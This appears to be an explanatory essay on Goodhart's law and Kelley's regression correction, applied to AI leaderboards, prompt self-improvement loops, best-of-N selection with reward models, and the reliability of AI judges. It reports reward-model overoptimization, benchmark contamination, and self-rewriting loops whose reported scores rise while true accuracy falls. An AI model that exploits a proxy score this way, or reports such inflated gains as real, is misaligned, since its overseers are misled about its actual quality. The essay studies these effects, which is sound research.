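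In the earlier example, if a college admits only people who score above 125, those who score 130 still have true scores averaging 124. Selecting by score removes people with other scores but doesn't change the group at 130. The correlation between observed and true scores does fall, from 0.89 among everyone to 0.56 among people who score above 130, because the selected people's scores are close together. The same would happen if the college picked the lowest scorers. This fall in correlation is mentioned and set aside in the objection, I think rightly.

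 For a single group, then, regressional Goodhart does not meet the paper's own definition.

The relation between score and goal can change if the mix of candidates changes. In the example with unequal precision, a score of 2 implies an expected goal of 0.80 when the groups are equally large. If the imprecisely measured group grows to nine-tenths of the candidates, the same score implies only 0.30, although nobody has cheated or changed in ability. If the selection itself causes the shift, the result looks much more like Goodhart's original law. For instance, people with erratic scores have the most to gain from a high pass mark, so more of them may apply once they hear of it. Making a separate Kelley estimate for each group avoids the problem, because a score of 2 still implies 1.8 in the precisely measured group and 0.2 in the other.

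The example also shows how close regressional Goodhart can be to the extremal kind. A chooser who had only seen scores up to 1, and who extended the trend in a straight line, would expect a goal value of about 1.9 from a candidate who scores 3, but the true figure is 0.48. The noise in each group is ordinary, but the pooled relation bends outside the range the chooser has seen. Manheim and Garrabrant describe this as one form of extremal Goodhart.

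### The trouble with "just use Bayes"

Demski and Garrabrant write that regressional Goodhart seems the easiest of the four types to beat, since you can "just use Bayes!" But they caution that the calculation is often too hard to carry out, and that its result is trustworthy only if the prior allows for the way the world really is.

Their example shows how a good prior can improve the choice of candidate. The goal has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and the proxy is the goal plus or minus 10, with equal probability. A candidate with a proxy value of 9 almost certainly has a goal of −1, because the alternative, 19, is extremely improbable. By the same reasoning, a candidate with a proxy value of −8 has a goal of 2 and is the better choice. Kelley's equation, with a reliability of 1/101, would put both candidates very close to 0 and keep them in the wrong order. It still gives the best linear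 prediction, but the best prediction here is far from linear. Even within one group, whether to choose the top scorer depends on the shape of the noise.

With normal distributions the correction is easy to calculate, but it depends on having the right mean and reliability. Errors in these figures can change who wins when candidates have separate figures, but can't alter the ranking when the same ones apply to everybody. The candidate who scored 130 on the less reliable measure lost to the one who scored 120 because the reliability was 0.5, but would be the better choice if it were actually above 0.6. The candidate with 104 lost to the one with 100 because the group means were 20 points apart, but would win if the true difference were less than 16. The correction is therefore most vulnerable to error in the cases where it affects the decision.

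Ben-Haim's main objection to Smith and Winkler's remedy is that it requires probability distributions the chooser may not know. A testing company can estimate them from thousands of earlier candidates, but someone comparing three unusual investments has no such record and may be guessing at both the mean and the reliability.

A fresh measurement avoids part of this difficulty. Garrabrant suggested choosing by one proxy and then using a second, with independent errors, to estimate how good the choice is. This gives an unbiased estimate without the chooser needing to know the group mean or the reliability. Retesting the winner alone corrects the estimate, but the chooser must also retest the runners-up to improve the choice.

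## Choosing AI models and outputs by noisy scores

Many choices in AI depend on noisy scores. Companies pick models from public rankings, programs keep changes to their own instructions when a test score goes up, and some systems write many answers but show only the one that another model scored highest. In each case the winner's score tends to be too high. Whether the choice itself is wrong depends on where the candidates come from and how the errors are distributed.

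### Leaderboards

A leaderboard ranks AI models by their average score on a fixed set of tasks, called a benchmark. SWE-bench Verified has 500 programming tasks from 12 software projects, and a model's score is the percentage it solves. Another 500 tasks of the same kind would give a slightly different percentage, so the score contains error in the sense of test theory. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimated how much this error inflates the top scores. In their February 2026 copy of the ranking, two of the 173 models tied for first place with 79.2 per cent. They estimated the inflation at 0.9 points, which leaves 78.3 per cent. The top score rose 13 times in 2025, and 7 of those rises were smaller than 0.9 points.

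Xu and colleagues could not test the models on new tasks, so they treated the 500 tasks as the whole population and drew smaller benchmarks from it. For each one, they drew 268 tasks at random, with repeats allowed, and ranked all the models again. The winner usually scored higher on the smaller benchmark than on all 500 tasks. The average difference over 5,000 draws is the inflation for a benchmark of 268 tasks. Noise in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks, so multiplying by √(268/500), or 0.73, converts this to the inflation for 500 tasks.

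The draws are smaller than the benchmark because models of equal ability will score slightly differently on the 500 tasks by luck, and with full-sized draws the method would count too much of that luck as real. Smaller draws are noisy enough to swamp these differences. To check the method, Xu and colleagues split the tasks of 14 benchmarks in half, ranked the models on one half and rescored the winner on the other. The correction reduced the average error in the winner's score from 2.38 points to 0.73.

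The resampling method's correction depends only on a model's rank. The model in first place loses 0.9 points, and the one in third loses 0.6. Kelley's equation would also use what the chooser knew beforehand, such as how related models had performed. If one of the tied leaders came from a much weaker family of models, Kelley's equation would give it a lower estimate than the other, but the resampling method gives both 78.3 per cent.

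All the models face the same 500 tasks, so the top scorer is still the best bet for someone who knows nothing else about them, though not a strong one. The two leaders came first in only 30.5 and 29.0 per cent of the draws, and the third-place model in 26.4 per cent. Xu and colleagues put 13 models in a leading tier whose order cannot be determined from the benchmark, so a buyer could reasonably choose among the top few on price. A longer benchmark would help, but halving the inflation takes about four times as many tasks.

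SWE-bench Verified has also lost value for reasons unrelated to luck. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page (2026) reports that OpenAI abandoned the benchmark in February 2026 because models had seen some of the problems in training and many of the tests OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions. These are problems of validity, as with the wordy mathematics test, and resampling cannot detect them. A model that has memorised a solution will succeed every time that task comes up, which raises its true score on the benchmark without making it a better programmer.

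### Programs that rewrite their own instructions

*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) studies the closest AI case to Kelley's paradox, in which language models repeatedly rewrite their own instructions. In each round, the model is given the current instruction and four of its mistakes, and writes four new versions. The program scores these on a small set of test items and adopts the best one if it beats the current instruction, a rule known as greedy acceptance. Hu and Tang also scored instructions on 600 items not used in the selection, to see how good they really were.

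Let x be the measured gain of a new version over the current one. Suppose that true gains have a mean of μ and a variance of s², and that the errors are independent with a variance of e². The reliability is then ρ = s²/(s² + e²), and by Kelley's equation the estimated true gain is ρx + (1 − ρ)μ. The program should accept the new version if this estimate is above zero, which means that:

x > −μ × (1 − ρ)/ρ = −μe²/s²

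Rewrites have a mean gain of μ over the current instruction, whose gain over itself is exactly zero. Greedy acceptance uses a threshold of zero, which is right only if μ is zero. If rewrites do harm on average, μ is negative and a new version needs a clear lead. That lead depends on the same factor, (1 − ρ)/ρ, as the lead a candidate from a lower-scoring group needs.

The mean true gain from a rewrite also changes as the loop goes on. The loops started from a single short sentence, which was easy to improve. On TREC, a task of sorting questions into 50 types, at least three-quarters of first rewrites improved on it. After that, only 4 to 39 per cent of rewrites improved on the current instruction, depending on the model and task. In pilot runs with the smallest model on TREC, the estimated mean true gain was +5.6 points for first rewrites (standard deviation 8.6) and −9.4 for later ones (standard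 deviation 7.1).

Suppose that the test has 16 items and, plausibly for so few, an error with a standard deviation of 8 points. A rewrite that gets one more item right than the current instruction has a measured gain of 6.25 points. The program should accept it if it is a first rewrite, since its estimated true gain is +5.9 points, but reject it if it is a later one, since the estimate is then −2.5 points. A later rewrite is worth accepting only if its measured gain is more than 11.9 points, which requires at least two more correct items. On two other tasks, however, even the first rewrites by this model did harm on average.

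All four versions in a round are compared with the same current instruction, so they share the error in its score. Hu and Tang's full rule allows for this by regressing the average gain of the four more strongly than the differences between them. The shared error does not change the ranking within a round, so it can only affect the decision to accept the top version.

In an extreme case, every rewrite does the same harm and their scores differ only by luck. If the program tests them on fresh items each round, every rewrite it greedily accepts shows a measured gain but makes the instruction worse. Hu and Tang call this regressional Goodhart. But if the program had to adopt one of the rewrites anyway, picking the top scorer would do no extra harm, since all are equally bad. The program's mistake is comparing the rewrites with the current instruction as if both had the same prior mean, which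 Kelley's paradox warns against.

In the main experiment, which reused the same test items in every round, the final instruction's score was 13 to 20 points too high with 16 items and 1 to 5 points too high with 256. On Banking77, a task of sorting bank customers' messages, scores in loops with 16 items rose by an average of 12.5 points while true accuracy fell by 0.6. Using more items sometimes led to better choices as well as more accurate scores. On TREC, the smallest model's true gain rose from 13.7 points with 16 items to 24.2 with 256, but on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, there was no clear improvement.

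Hu and Tang then tried the Bayesian rule, using the means and variances from their pilot runs. It did not beat greedy acceptance. With 16 items, it was 2.1 points behind on average, with a standard error of 1.1. The deficit could be due to chance, but the benefit that theory predicted did not appear.

One likely reason is that test items are reused. An instruction that wins by luck keeps its inflated score, and later rewrites have to beat that score on the same items. Greedy acceptance may therefore already have a hidden threshold, and the Bayesian rule adds a second. Hu and Tang found signs of this but did not isolate the cause. Their figures for the prior were also rough, and on GSM8K, where the rule did worst, those figures came from a single pilot run. The pilot calculation also subtracted too much noise when estimating s², and an s² that is too small makes the threshold for harmful rewrites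 too high.

A fresh test corrects the reported gain more dependably. Scoring the first and latest instructions on 64 new items removed the average bias and cut the typical error from 15.5 points to 5.7.

### Picking the best of many answers

In *best-of-N selection*, a language model writes N answers to the same prompt, a reward model scores them, and the user gets the answer with the highest score. The reward model is trained to predict which answers people will prefer. Its score is a proxy for the goal, which is the real quality of the answer.

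In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied what happens to the true reward as selection gets harder. Because human ratings are expensive, they treated a large reward model's scores as the true reward. They trained smaller reward models on its judgements and used the smaller models' scores for selection. If a small model's score were the true reward plus independent normal error, Kelley's equation would apply, and the true reward would rise by ρ for each extra point of score. In the experiments, the true reward rose at first and then fell, so independent normal error can't fully explain the results.

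Gao and colleagues mainly blamed extremal Goodhart. Hard selection picks answers unlike those the reward model was trained on, such as very long ones, and the model's scores are less reliable for such answers. They also noted that the error might not be normally distributed, and later work has shown how much this matters.

Suppose that half of all answers are correct, with a goal value of 1, and half are wrong, with a value of 0. The reward model's score is the goal plus an error. The chance that an answer with a given score is correct then depends on the kind of error:

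| Kind of error | Score of 2 | Score of 5 | Score of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, standard deviation 1 | 82% | 99% | almost 100% |
| Laplace (two-sided exponential), scale 1 | 73% | 73% | 73% |
| Heavy-tailed (Student's t, 3 degrees of freedom) | 75% | 68% | 55% |
| Normal, standard deviation 1 for correct answers and 2 for wrong ones | 67% | 2% | almost 0% |

A correct answer needs an error of 4 to score 5, and a wrong one needs an error of 5. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the smaller error is 90 times as probable, so the answer is almost certainly correct. If they follow a Laplace distribution, it is only 2.7 times as probable, and this ratio stays the same at higher scores. Extreme errors are much more common under a heavy-tailed distribution. An error of 20 is then nearly as probable as an error of 19, so a score of 20 does little to distinguish a correct answer from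 a wrong one, and the chance that the answer is correct falls back toward 50 per cent.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, proved results of this kind for several distributions. When the goal has an upper limit and the error follows a power law, a common heavy-tailed form, harder selection first raises the average goal value and then lowers it back to its level without selection. If the goal is also heavy-tailed, the outcome depends on which tail is heavier.

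Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, worked out what this means for best-of-N. Let Q(u) be the average quality of answers whose scores are higher than a share u of all answers to the prompt. The expected quality of the winner is then:

V(N) = ∫₀¹ Q(u) × N × u^(N−1) du

As N grows, the weights N × u^(N−1) concentrate near u = 1. At N = 64, nearly half of the weight is on the top 1 per cent of scores. A reward model can therefore rank most answers well and still select badly if quality drops at the highest scores. Increasing N can reduce expected quality only if Q decreases somewhere.

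The last row of the table resembles the earlier example of two groups measured with unequal precision, except that the noisier group is now also worse. Nearly all the extreme scores belong to wrong answers, and with a large enough N, the top-scoring answer is worse than one picked at random. El-Mhamdi and Hoang proved that the damage can be unlimited. In their example, the error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of quality, but its tail is heavier for worse candidates.

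A link between error and quality is not always so harmful. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) showed that if quality and error are jointly normal and quality varies more than error, harder selection still raises quality, whatever the correlation between them. But the paper also gives a heavy-tailed example in which harder selection drives quality down to its minimum. Quality falls faster when the tail is lighter, because a large error is then stronger evidence of a poor candidate.

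In these harmful cases, choosing the highest score is a mistake. In the last row of the table, someone who knew the error distributions would prefer an answer that scored 2 to one that scored 5. To find out how common this is, Gui and colleagues tested 13 reward models on five kinds of task, with 32 answers to each prompt. In 6 of the 65 combinations of model and task, the answers in the top eighth of scores were worse than average. All six involved writing code. With one reward model, accuracy was highest at N = 2 and 5.9 percentage points lower at N = 32. They then used half of the data to decide where to cap N and the other half to test the cap. Compared with always using 32 answers, the cap raised accuracy by 9.2 points in the six bad combinations, but by only 0.9 points across all 65. The test cannot show whether the other reward models would remain safe with more than 32 answers.

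Another remedy is to distrust high scores for unusual answers. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) trained a small network on typical answers to predict the reward model's internal representation of them. Because the network predicts poorly on unfamiliar answers, they subtracted a multiple of its prediction error from the reward. On GSM8K, accuracy with the reward model alone peaked at 79.3 per cent and fell to 71.5 per cent at N = 512. With the penalty, it was 81.1 per cent at N = 512.

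The penalty has a similar effect to giving unfamiliar answers a lower reliability, but it only lowers scores, whereas Kelley's equation would also pull low scores up. On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult and mostly non-mathematical tasks, Yu and colleagues did best by ignoring the reward model's score and using the penalty alone. At N = 512, accuracy was 22.1 per cent with the penalty alone, 11.0 per cent with both, and 1.7 per cent with the reward model alone. Some of the benefit may come from format, since the penalty favours answers laid out in the expected way.

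### The reliability of an AI judge

Applying Kelley's equation to AI scores requires a value for ρ. Developers often use a language model to judge other models' answers, but calculating the judge's reliability once and using that value everywhere does not work, as Zhu (2026) shows in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*. Claude Haiku 4.5 marked short science answers against checklists of ten points, and Zhu knew the correct verdict on every point because the answers were written to specification. On the 180 answers with usable verdicts, a standard reliability coefficient was 0.5223 for the judge's verdicts and 0.5231 for the correct verdicts, which contain no marking errors.

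The coefficient measures how consistently the ten points on the checklist rank the answers, and this depends heavily on how much the answers differ in quality. The near-tie is partly a coincidence, because the judge's errors clustered within particular answers, which made its verdicts look more consistent. The judge got 4.72 per cent of verdicts wrong, and errors scattered independently at the same rates would have lowered the coefficient to about 0.47. The experiment used one judge and only 13 questions, but Zhu's simulations show the same problem more generally. With the error rate held at 4.72 per cent, changing the spread of quality among the answers moved the coefficient from 0.01 to 0.68.

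A value of ρ from one population therefore cannot be used for another, just as an examination's reliability falls among pupils of similar ability. In Zhu's simulations, a judge's coefficient was 0.68 on answers that varied widely in quality but about 0.10 on answers of similar quality. Best-of-N selection often compares answers of similar quality, because one model wrote them all in reply to one prompt. A developer who used 0.68 there would keep about two-thirds of each difference in score, when the correct share under Kelley's equation is about a tenth.
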